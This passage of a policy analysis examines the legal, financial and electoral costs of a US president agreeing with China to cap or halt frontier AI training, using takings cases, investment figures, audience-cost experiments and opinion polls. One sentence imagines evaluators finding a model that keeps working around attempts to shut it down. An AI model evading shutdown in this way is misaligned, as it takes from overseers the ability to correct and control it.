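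The comparison with a data center is fairly close. Under a training cap, the owner could still run existing models and charge for them. Investors would have some trouble claiming that a limit surprised them, since governments were already debating limits on AI when they invested. A general safety rule also looks very different from a seizure. A court could see a full halt as more burdensome, but even then the government would have a strong precedent. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful wartime work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. A pause would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, since the Court found in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

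Companies might have a stronger case against the inspections. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation if it promised to keep them confidential and then used or disclosed them. An agreement that let Chinese inspectors read an American laboratory's training records could lead to such a claim. In 2021, the Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking, but it left room for the government to require inspections as a condition of a license. Congress could reduce both risks by making inspection a condition of a license to train large models and by limiting what inspectors may copy.

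The companies would also sue one another. A tenant might argue that a halt had destroyed the purpose of its lease and that it no longer owed rent, but courts rarely accept this when the tenant can still use the building, and lenders often insist on clauses that require payment whatever happens. OpenAI would probably still owe SB Energy its rent after a training cap, and if it couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to.

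### How much a cap or a halt would expose

Data center owners would lose less from a training cap if few of their chips were used for the training it restricted. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training.

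A laboratory running its chips at 40 percent of full speed would need about 32,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H200 to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that by the end of 2028 the New Mexico campus alone will have computing power equal to 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are about as fast as the H200. If the whole campus could work on one run at the same efficiency, it would finish in about 14 hours. A cap of 10²⁶ operations on single runs would leave nearly all of the campus free for other work.

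That doesn't mean customers already use the rest. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. Research includes many experiments that might each stay far below a cap. The balance is probably different outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that these laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and few other users train models anywhere near the frontier.

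The example below compares three kinds of limit using Anthropic's commitments. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves a firm commitment of $681.6 billion. The example assumes that without a limit, Anthropic would have used 70 percent of the capacity this pays for on research and 30 percent on customers, close to the split in early 2026. The exposed sum is the firm commitment multiplied by the share of capacity that loses its planned use, and then by the share of that capacity for which Anthropic finds no other use.

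| Limit | Capacity losing its planned use | Share of that with no other use | Exposed commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁶ operations on single runs | 10% | 50% | $34 billion |
| Lower cap that also limits experiments | 35% | 50% | $119 billion |
| Full halt to developing more capable models | 70% | 75% | $358 billion |

The percentages in the table are guesses. The last row assumes that reuse is harder under a halt because every laboratory would try to rent out spare chips at once. The three results would be $68 billion, $239 billion and $477 billion if Anthropic could reuse none of the displaced capacity, and zero if customers took all of it.

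Some people who want a slowdown expect that much of the computing could be put to other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company cuts research on more capable models from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent and gives 51 percent to customers. Anthropic also expects its own allocation to change if laboratories coordinate on a slower pace (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Without an agreement, the trend may be toward more training. *Dylan Patel* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), an interview with the chip analyst of that name, describes a coming shift from running models to training them. If that happens, a cap imposed by a later president would put more money at risk than the same cap would today.

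Only a small part of the loss, about $37 billion, would come in the first year. That estimate comes from applying the table's shares for a full halt to the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes that year. The rest would come due over many years, giving Anthropic time to renegotiate.

Kaplan's figures also make a cap less useful for restraint. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that they were bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power, because somebody outside the monitored data centers might be able to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But the cap least objectionable to investors would also do the least to restrain laboratories. If better methods keep reducing the computing a model needs, negotiators will have to lower the cap or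 restrict experiments as well, which would move the investment at risk from the first row of the table toward the second.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set limits partly by a different measure, "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Such a limit would account for better methods as well as more chips. But it would miss the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and the example's figures do not apply to it.

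### Shareholders, savers and builders

Investors would react to a cap long before any court ruled. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power. A signed agreement to restrict the largest models would give lenders and shareholders a strong reason to reconsider lending and investing.

A sharp fall in the markets can change a president's mind. In April 2025, the S&P 500 fell about 12 percent in four trading days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. On April 9, after bond prices had also fallen, he suspended most of the tariffs for 90 days and said that people had been getting "yippy". Trump could undo the tariffs himself, but a president who had just signed an agreement with Beijing would find it harder to back out.

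The losses would reach well beyond Silicon Valley. About six in ten American adults own shares, often through a retirement account. In late 2025, seven technology companies made up roughly a third of the S&P 500, so a teacher whose pension fund held an index fund had a large stake in AI without choosing it. Most of the direct loss would fall on the rich, because the wealthiest tenth of households own close to 90 percent of the shares that households hold. A worker with a small retirement account might lose little but still hear about the fall in the news.

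Some shareholders could even gain from a cap. Anthropic's computing costs equaled 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, and much of that spending went to research that the company could not stop without falling behind its rivals. If every laboratory had to stop making larger models at the same time, each could save money without losing its competitive position. Chipmakers and builders would not benefit in this way, and neither would investors who had paid for growth that only better models could bring.

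Slower growth may worry a president more than falling share prices. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in American output in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates how much growth would disappear without AI, because the United States imports many of the chips, so spending on them adds less to its output. Furman also noted that other industries might have grown faster if interest rates and electricity prices had been lower. Still, a sudden end to data center construction could push a slow economy into recession, and voters would probably blame the president who caused it.

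Construction jobs are easier to see. OpenAI promises 35,000 at the Ohio campus and 2,500 permanent jobs afterward. If the project stopped in 2029, thousands of workers in one part of Ohio would lose their jobs, and their members of Congress would know whom to blame. A cap that still let the campus run existing models might spare most of those jobs, if OpenAI and its lenders still thought the campus was worth finishing.

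### Opposition to data centers

Many Americans would welcome fewer data centers. Candidates who favored restricting them won in the November 2026 elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). By mid-November, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* listed only eight projects that had met resistance from local people or courts, compared with the 96 large AI sites running or under construction.

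Texas may be the most important case, because OpenAI has two large campuses there. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until the state had new safeguards. That promise did not prevent her from winning, though she could have won for many other reasons. Thomas reports that the state approved about 5 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers in roughly the week before November 20. Builders therefore already have permits that she might find hard to revoke.

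National polls also show opposition to data centers. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71 percent of adults opposed building an AI data center in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54 percent said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

OpenAI has responded to the opposition. Radar Digital reports that after the elections the company was considering whether to revise its capacity expectations for the next year. OpenAI also announced new commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It has proposed calling data centers "compute campuses" (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*), which suggests it thinks the old name has become a liability.

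A president could not simply claim this opposition as support for a training cap. Gallup asked about data centers in people's own area and Pew asked about the environment, but neither result concerns what the models might do. Someone who objects to a noisy data center across the road may be happy for OpenAI to train the same model in another state.

The president would also have to tell investors and opponents of data centers different things. Investors would want to hear that data centers would stay full of paying customers after a training cap, but a full data center uses as much electricity and water as its neighbors feared. To win those neighbors' votes, the president would also have to slow construction or make the companies pay for their own power, and a training cap alone would do neither. A full halt would reduce demand for new data centers much more, but it would cause larger losses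 for everyone who had paid for the existing ones.

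## Whether voters punish a president for changing course

Even voters with no personal stake could turn against a president who gave up the AI race, simply because the president had promised to win it. Political scientists call this an audience cost, the support a leader loses at home for saying one thing and then doing another in foreign policy.

The modern form of the idea comes from Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modeled a crisis between two countries as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and suffers more the longer the public confrontation has gone on. Fearon wanted to explain how governments find out whether a rival is bluffing. If backing down would hurt a leader politically, a leader who keeps escalating is probably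 willing to fight.

Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a president who promised to win the race cannot afford to stop. That conclusion needs four premises:

- Voters noticed the promise.
- They will notice when the president breaks it.
- They dislike leaders who say one thing and do another.
- Neither the new policy nor the reasons for it will make up for that dislike.

Experiments provide good evidence that voters dislike inconsistency, but they count against the claim that nothing can make up for it. It is harder to judge whether voters would notice a reversal, because researchers usually give respondents all the information they need.

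### Whether voters notice

In a typical experiment, people read what a president said and, a few lines later, what the president did. Hardly anyone follows foreign policy that closely. The results show how people react once they know about a broken promise, but when a real president breaks one, many people usually won't know about it.

Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. The United States has a free press, but voters may not read its coverage of technical subjects such as computing thresholds.

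Presidents have considerable influence over how much voters expect of them. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) reports two large survey experiments on representative samples, which found that a president's own rhetoric determines how large the political cost is. Few voters will have read Executive Order 14179, but many more may have heard Trump say that whoever wins with AI wins. A president who repeats that line at every rally has more to take back later. Candidates who think they might want a training cap would do well to promise "safe" or "strong" American AI instead.

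A successor who had never promised to win the race would have less to explain than Trump, because audience costs fall on leaders who break their own promises. This would be true even if opponents quoted what the successor's party had said.

Whether voters notice the change depends on what the president signs. Most people would not see an incident channel or a set of testing standards as a broken promise. They would be much more likely to notice a low training cap signed beside Xi, and the president's opponents would point it out to those who missed it.

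Press criticism could spread the news of a reversal without making voters react more harshly. LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022) describes an experiment about a politician who supported raising a policy cap and then switched. Respondents thought less of the politician after the switch, but media criticism may have softened their reaction. They also stopped seeing the politician as "liberal" and placed the politician closer to "moderate", so a switch can change which voters feel close to a leader as well as how many approve.

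### How much voters dislike inconsistency

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Tomz gave about 1,100 American adults a story in which one country invades its neighbor. In one version, the US president stays out. In another, the president threatens to push the invader back and then does nothing. Support for the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, even though American troops stayed home in both versions. Support dropped more when the president had escalated further before backing down, as Fearon's model predicts.

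Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, used nearly the same story with 2,226 Americans recruited online in the summer of 2014. They added a president who does the opposite, promising to stay out and then sending troops, which they call "backing in". Woodrow Wilson did something similar when he campaigned on keeping the country out of the First World War and then took it in. Each respondent read one of six randomly assigned versions and said whether they approved of how the president handled the situation.

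| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops after receiving new information | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out after receiving new information | 65% |

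A president who threatened to send troops and then backed out did 22 points worse than one who had stayed out all along. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops did 12 points worse than one who had threatened to send them and then did. Giving up the AI race is closer to backing out, because the president had promised to do something and then stopped. If voters reacted the same way, it would hurt the president more than the other kind of reversal.

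The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the country, though Levy and colleagues got similar results within subgroups. The 12-point penalty for backing in is less certain than the 22-point penalty for backing out. Several other teams have also found a penalty for backing out, but Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the experiment and did not find one for backing in.

Both Tomz's 16 points and Levy's 22 come from comparing a president who broke a promise with one who never made it. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that this comparison mixes people who dislike the inconsistency with people who dislike the threat itself and would have disapproved even if the president had carried it out. They call the second reaction a belligerence cost. After separating the two reactions in an experiment, they concluded that the usual design may exaggerate how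 much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the reaction depends a lot on who the leader's supporters are.

Levy's figures roughly suggest that these respondents did not punish the threat on average. The president who made the threat and carried it out got 53 percent approval, slightly more than the one who stayed out. But that average could combine doves who strongly opposed the threat with hawks who strongly supported it. In that case, a president whose voters are mostly doves or mostly hawks would get a different response.

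The distinction matters for a president who has already campaigned on beating China. Some voters never wanted a race and may have turned against the president over it years earlier. Stopping the race would not lose their support again and might win some of it back. Since the president has already made the promise, the useful comparison is between stopping and continuing. Trager and Vavreck similarly criticized Tomz's experiment, which showed that backing down lost a president support but did not show whether going to war would have lost more.

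Researchers also disagree about why people dislike inconsistency. Levy and colleagues found that worries about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained a good part of it. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which some Americans read about a US president who backed down and others read about a foreign leader who did. They disapproved of both, although a foreign leader's empty threat does not affect America's reputation. If people are mainly judging the leader's character, their dislike could carry over fairly easily from wars to technology policy, and a president could not remove it just by showing that allies still trusted the United States.

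Trump has changed position so often that many people wonder whether the usual rules apply to him. McDonald, Croco and Turitto ask this in the title of their 2019 article on his foreign policy reversals, *Teflon Don or Politics as Usual?* Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect*, tested it with a survey experiment and found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on him for backing down. This is a little surprising in such a polarized country, and it suggests that Trump could not count on his own party to overlook a reversal on AI, though losing 15 points of approval on one issue does not mean he would lose those people's votes.

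### What a good reason is worth

Levy's most encouraging result for a president who wants to stop is that approval for backing down rose from 29 to 65 percent when the survey added that the president had received new information. That was 14 points higher than approval for staying out from the beginning.

Levy and colleagues borrowed this part of the design from *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), in which Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz compared a president who never got involved with one who made a threat and then dropped it because of new information. Approval was 33 percent for the president who never got involved and 39 percent for the one who changed course. The six-point difference was too small to be statistically reliable, so the safest reading is that the explanation canceled the penalty. Levendusky and Horowitz also found that people's view of the president's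 competence was strongly related to whether they punished a change. A president looks competent when responding to new facts, but if there is no visible reason for the change, the threat may look like a mistake.

The "new information" in Levy's survey was that the president had information suggesting that involvement was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. In a smaller follow-up, Levy and colleagues tested these two parts separately. Each reduced the penalty, and the president's information reduced it slightly more than the experts' agreement did.

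A president who wanted to cap AI training could try to justify the reversal with new evidence. Government evaluators might find that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that it kept working around attempts to shut it down. The president could then say that the race had made sense before those findings.

I would expect the real effect to be a good deal smaller than 36 points. 

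Survey respondents were told the new information as fact, and told that the experts agreed. A real president would have to persuade people, and AI researchers would immediately contradict each other in public. Some of the evidence would probably be secret. People have been warning about the dangers of AI for years, so the evidence would also have to be new, and a president who had dismissed the earlier warnings would need to explain what had changed.

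Voters may be suspicious to begin with. Levy and colleagues found that respondents who had received no explanation were 8 points less likely to think the president had acted on new information when the president had backed out than when the president had backed in. If a president gave up the race without explaining why, the public might not assume there was a good reason.

### Voters who prefer the new policy

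Some voters will be glad that the president changed course, whatever they think of broken promises. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark (2021) found a case in which such approval outweighed the dislike of inconsistency. They ran survey experiments in January and April 2019, about a year into the trade war between the United States and China. The experiments described a hypothetical president who left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them but backed down, or raised them as threatened. The tariffs applied to China, Canada or an unnamed country.

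Americans rated the president lower for threatening tariffs, but they generally supported backing down. Casler and Clark think this is because consumers did not want to pay for the tariffs. They note that threats of economic sanctions in general produce the usual audience costs, so the public's reaction seems to depend on whether voters expect to pay for the policy themselves, not simply on whether the threat is military or economic.

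Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the AI race, and its result could support either side. If voters blame the race for higher electricity bills or lost jobs, they might welcome a training cap as respondents welcomed the end of a tariff threat. If they think a cap would shrink their retirement savings, self-interest would give them a reason to oppose it. Casler and Clark also warn that self-interest matters only if people connect the policy with their own finances, which they often fail to do. Their respondents had heard about tariffs for a year, while far fewer people have heard of a training cap.

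People without a settled opinion may care most about consistency. *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) reports an experiment in which breaking a trade agreement mattered most to people who had no strong views on trade. The others mostly judged whether they liked the policy. If the same is true of AI, a president would gain by persuading people of the case for a cap well before signing one, because voters who had made up their minds would pay less attention to the old promise.

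A popular reversal can still hurt a president's image. Friedman (2022) argues in *How Leaders Use Foreign Policy Positions to Shape their Personal Images* that presidents and candidates take hawkish positions to look like strong leaders, sometimes more hawkish than voters want. His evidence includes a survey experiment and records from presidential campaigns. A poll showing that most Americans want limits on AI would therefore overstate what a president could gain by agreeing to them, since some of the same people might think the president looked weak. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) that hawkish leaders may lose less support for a peaceful gesture than dovish ones.

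### Why real examples are hard to find

If audience costs are as large as 16 or 22 points, many leaders should have suffered them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for cases in crises since 1945 and reported in a 2011 article that they had found hardly any. They gave four reasons. Leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back out of them. The public cares more about what a leader does than whether it matches what the leader said. People also care about national honor whether or not anyone has made a threat. Authoritarian governments, which are often the target of threats, do not seem to think about American domestic politics in the way the theory requires.

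Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that a leader who expects severe punishment for backing down will avoid making the threat, or will carry it out, so the cases that would bring the worst punishment never happen. Historians would then find few audience costs even if leaders feared them constantly. This makes the theory hard to test against history, which is why researchers turned to experiments. Eighteen years after Fearon's article, Gartzke and Lupu concluded in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that there was no compelling empirical case for or against the theory.

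*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a foreign leader who threatens a US military base and then does nothing. They expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat, and they expected nearly the same drop in a dictatorship as in a democracy. So ordinary people do understand audience costs in other countries, which is evidence against the claim that foreign audiences don't. The experiment can't show whether officials in Beijing understand them.

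The expected drop was also larger than the 16 or 22 points that Tomz and Levy found when they asked Americans about their own president. The scenarios differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, if White House advisers make similar guesses, they may fear a reversal more than they need to.

Snyder and Borghard's objection suggests that voters might not punish a president much for breaking a promise to win the AI race. But if voters care about national honor regardless of promises, they could punish a president who appeared to give in to China, even one who had avoided the word "race" for years. In the few cases where Snyder and Borghard did find audience costs, the public had been hawkish before the leader made any threat. Polls can help measure how hawkish Americans are about AI.

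### From invasions to AI

None of these experiments covered AI, and the size of the penalty probably differs between an invasion and a technology race.

The promise to win the AI race is vaguer than the threat to send troops that Levy and colleagues studied. They suggest that people punished backing out more than backing in partly because the threat specified what would trigger it. The president had said that troops would go in if the attack continued, but none went when it did. "Winning the AI race" has no such trigger and no agreed finish line, so a president who accepted a cap while American companies were ahead could say that the United States had already won. Voters may not believe that, but it would be harder to disprove than a claim to have sent troops.

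Time matters too, because the respondents gave their verdict within minutes, before any opponent or ally of the president had commented. Voters would judge a training cap months or years after the signing. By then they might have forgotten the promise, or they might have seen many advertisements about it. China could also have cheated, or a dangerous model might have made the cap look wise. Levy and colleagues deliberately left out the consequences of the president's decision, but voters in an election would know some of them.

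Other differences could make the penalty larger. The president in the experiments made one statement about one crisis, while two administrations have spent years telling Americans that the country must stay ahead in AI. The rival is also a named country, China, which many voters distrust. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would pay to remind voters of the old promise.

The general pattern probably carries over to AI policy, so people would dislike an unexplained reversal, but they would mind a reversal less if they got a convincing reason or preferred the new policy. The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over, because Casler and Clark got a different result about backing down just by replacing troops with tariffs.

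### Adding up the effects

The effect of a reversal on a president's approval can be written as a simple sum:

**N = G − P + J**

N is the percentage of people who approve of a president who changes course, minus the percentage who approve of one who keeps racing. G is the gain from people who prefer the new policy, which is negative if more people prefer the old one. P is the penalty for inconsistency, and J is the support the president wins back by justifying the change.

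The number for each term comes from Levy's six groups. The example below is an illustration, not a forecast, because the numbers measure reactions to an imaginary invasion. It treats giving up the race as backing out of a threat, and includes backing in for comparison.

| | Backing out | Backing in |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for keeping to the original course | 53% | 51% |
| Effect of the policy itself (G) | −2 | +2 |
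| Penalty for inconsistency (−P) | −22 | −12 |
| Effect of new information (J) | +36 | +10 |
| Net change (N) | **+12** | **0** |
| Approval after the change | 65% | 51% |

A president who backs out of a threat for a good reason ends up 12 points ahead of one who carries it out, but would end up 24 points behind without any reason. Having a good reason therefore makes a 36-point difference.

If the president's explanation were half as effective as the one in the survey, J would be 18 and the president would lose 6 points. The president would break even if the explanation kept two-thirds of its effect. If approval for a training cap were 10 points higher than approval for racing, leaving aside the broken promise, a third would be enough. If it were 10 points lower, the president would need almost nine-tenths, which would be hard to achieve with a speech about AI safety tests.

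The penalty is smaller when fewer people know about the promise. If only half the public knew about it and the rest judged only the policy itself, the penalty for an unexplained reversal would be 13 points instead of 24.

The sum assumes that the effects add up, but people who like the new policy may also be more willing to accept the reasons for it. It also measures only approval of how a president handled one situation. Someone who disapproves of a training cap may still vote for the president because of taxes or abortion, so a 6-point loss in approval could mean a much smaller loss in votes, though that might still affect the result of a close election.

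### If a later president broke the agreement

A president who resumed the race after the United States had accepted a cap would be breaking a promise of restraint, which is more like backing in. In Levy's experiment, backing in lost the president 12 points, but almost none when there was new information. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment and found no detectable loss from backing in.

Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to promise this publicly, so that voters would punish a president who broke the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do so for a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. They also think the rewards of a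 decisive lead in AI could be far larger than any ordinary audience cost.

That promise is about how to use AI, while a training cap would limit what companies could build, but the same doubt applies to the cap. Voters might noticeably punish a president for leaving the race but barely punish the next one for rejoining it.

Patell and Guest consider having the United States place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke a promise to China. The penalty would then not depend on whether voters cared about the promise. They acknowledge that governments have little experience with such arrangements, and that even a large deposit might seem small compared with the gains from cheating.

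## What Americans say about racing, slowing down and dealing with China

If enough voters already prefer limits on AI, the popularity of a training cap could make up for the president's broken promise. Polls suggest that many Americans want limits, but pollsters usually asked about something other than a deal with China. A truck driver may think AI is moving too fast because it threatens his job, without believing it could wipe out humanity. Someone who does fear that may still want the United States to stay ahead of China. And people who would support slowing down American companies might not trust Beijing to slow down Chinese ones.

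### Whether AI is moving too fast

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

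Americans had given much the same answer earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent said too slowly, and 16 percent were not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from May 9 to 11, 71 percent said it was advancing too quickly.

AP-NORC and Pew recruit respondents at random, while YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take polls and then adjusts the results to match the population. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves sign-up polls out of its comparison of surveys because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 percent did when Pew asked a random sample. YouGov's result on the pace of AI is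 close to the others, so the difference in method probably matters little here.

People who think AI is moving too fast disagree about what to do. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four descriptions of what American AI companies should do. 47 percent chose to slow down, and 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

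However, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from that month in which 48 percent of more than 2,000 adults agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Some people who accept a pause over carrying on probably prefer slowing down when that is also an option. That preference helps a president who wants a training cap more than one who wants a halt to superintelligence.

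### Whether AI is dangerous

Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair, but "could potentially" covers even small risks, and a person who put the risk at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

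More Americans think AI could destroy humanity than think it is likely to. About two-thirds of respondents in the Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain it could. In a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument in late May and early June, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The polls also differ in timing and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But a president who cited the Politico poll as evidence that most Americans expect AI to kill them would be misreading it.

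In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A training cap might reduce both dangers by preventing developers from building the most capable models. But voters who mainly fear criminals using chatbots could reasonably ask why the president was not restricting criminals' access instead.

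Broader questions about AI also draw more negative than positive answers. Roser compared five random-sample surveys and found this pattern in every one. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In an October Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

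### Whether the United States should stay ahead

Americans are less united about the race than their presidents have been. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of adults consider it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent consider it somewhat important, and 22 percent consider it not too important or not at all important. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026.

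RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports results largely similar to Pew's, although it sounds much more hawkish. In RAND's survey, 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10, while Pew's top two groups add up to 77 percent. About three-quarters of Americans think leadership matters at least somewhat, and fewer than half think it matters a great deal. In RAND's survey, 72 percent also rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher.

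In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government's AI policy to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Slightly fewer than half gave competing with China that much importance (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Many Americans also believe the country is losing. In Pew's June survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. A president would therefore find it harder to defend a cap by announcing that America had already won, which would surprise most of the audience. Opponents could say that the cap would freeze a Chinese lead. The president could answer that it would stop a rival from pulling further ahead, though that would be odd to say while American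 companies were in front.

Leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 56 percent of people aged 65 and older but to only 26 percent of those under 30. Since older Americans vote at higher rates, voters probably favor the race somewhat more than adults overall.

### When respondents have to choose

People can want both safety and leadership in AI, but a Gallup survey in spring 2025 asked them to choose between safety rules and faster development. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to outcompete China in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules for AI, even if that meant slower progress. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

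That result is more credible because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want it. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent worried about stolen bank details would have chosen the same answer as one worried about superintelligence. It was also about keeping rules, which most people find easier to support than adding new ones, and it did not mention China.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had a similar result. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 percent put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent put innovation first. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

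Two pollsters with different politics included China in the choice they gave respondents. One of them, Change Research, which also polls for Democratic campaigns, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. Yet a majority in the firm's March 2025 survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow down Chinese AI.

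The other poll came from America's New Majority Project, which the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich founded. Respondents said whether they preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible or to limit it, then answered again after considering the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for maximum speed rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits. Some of the increase may come from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted to hear, since they had just answered the same question. The poll is also a few years old.

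In July 2024, TIME reported on a poll in which large majorities of both parties rejected the case for racing China without domestic limits on AI. The poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, and the questions linked limits to national security as well as safety.

The evidence is fairly consistent that mentioning China makes Americans more willing to race, but that most still prefer not to. That preference is easy to express in a survey, where respondents don't have to watch a Chinese company release a better model than any American one, or a pension fund lose a tenth of its value.

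### An agreement with China

All of these questions are about the United States limiting itself. A mutual agreement would require China to stop too, so some people who reject a unilateral slowdown might accept one. Others would be more hostile to an agreement because it would mean relying on a promise from Beijing.

Pollsters have asked much less about dealing with China than about speed or danger, although it is the question closest to a president's decision. America's New Majority Project found that only 4 percent of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party "to comply", rising to 16 percent among Generation Z. A president would therefore have to talk about inspections from the beginning, because nearly everyone who liked the idea of a cap would still want to know how the United States could catch China cheating.

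Americans' general views of China have softened somewhat. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research group, found in 2025 that 53 percent of Americans favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Some of them may have had trade in mind, so the result is little evidence that Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in the United States.

Polls on the nuclear agreement with Iran show how much the description of a deal can affect support for it. In July 2015, a Washington Post-ABC News poll described the main terms, including inspections and the return of sanctions if Iran cheated, and 56 percent of Americans supported the agreement. Pew asked about it in the same week without describing the terms. Among people who had heard of the agreement, 38 percent approved and 48 percent disapproved.

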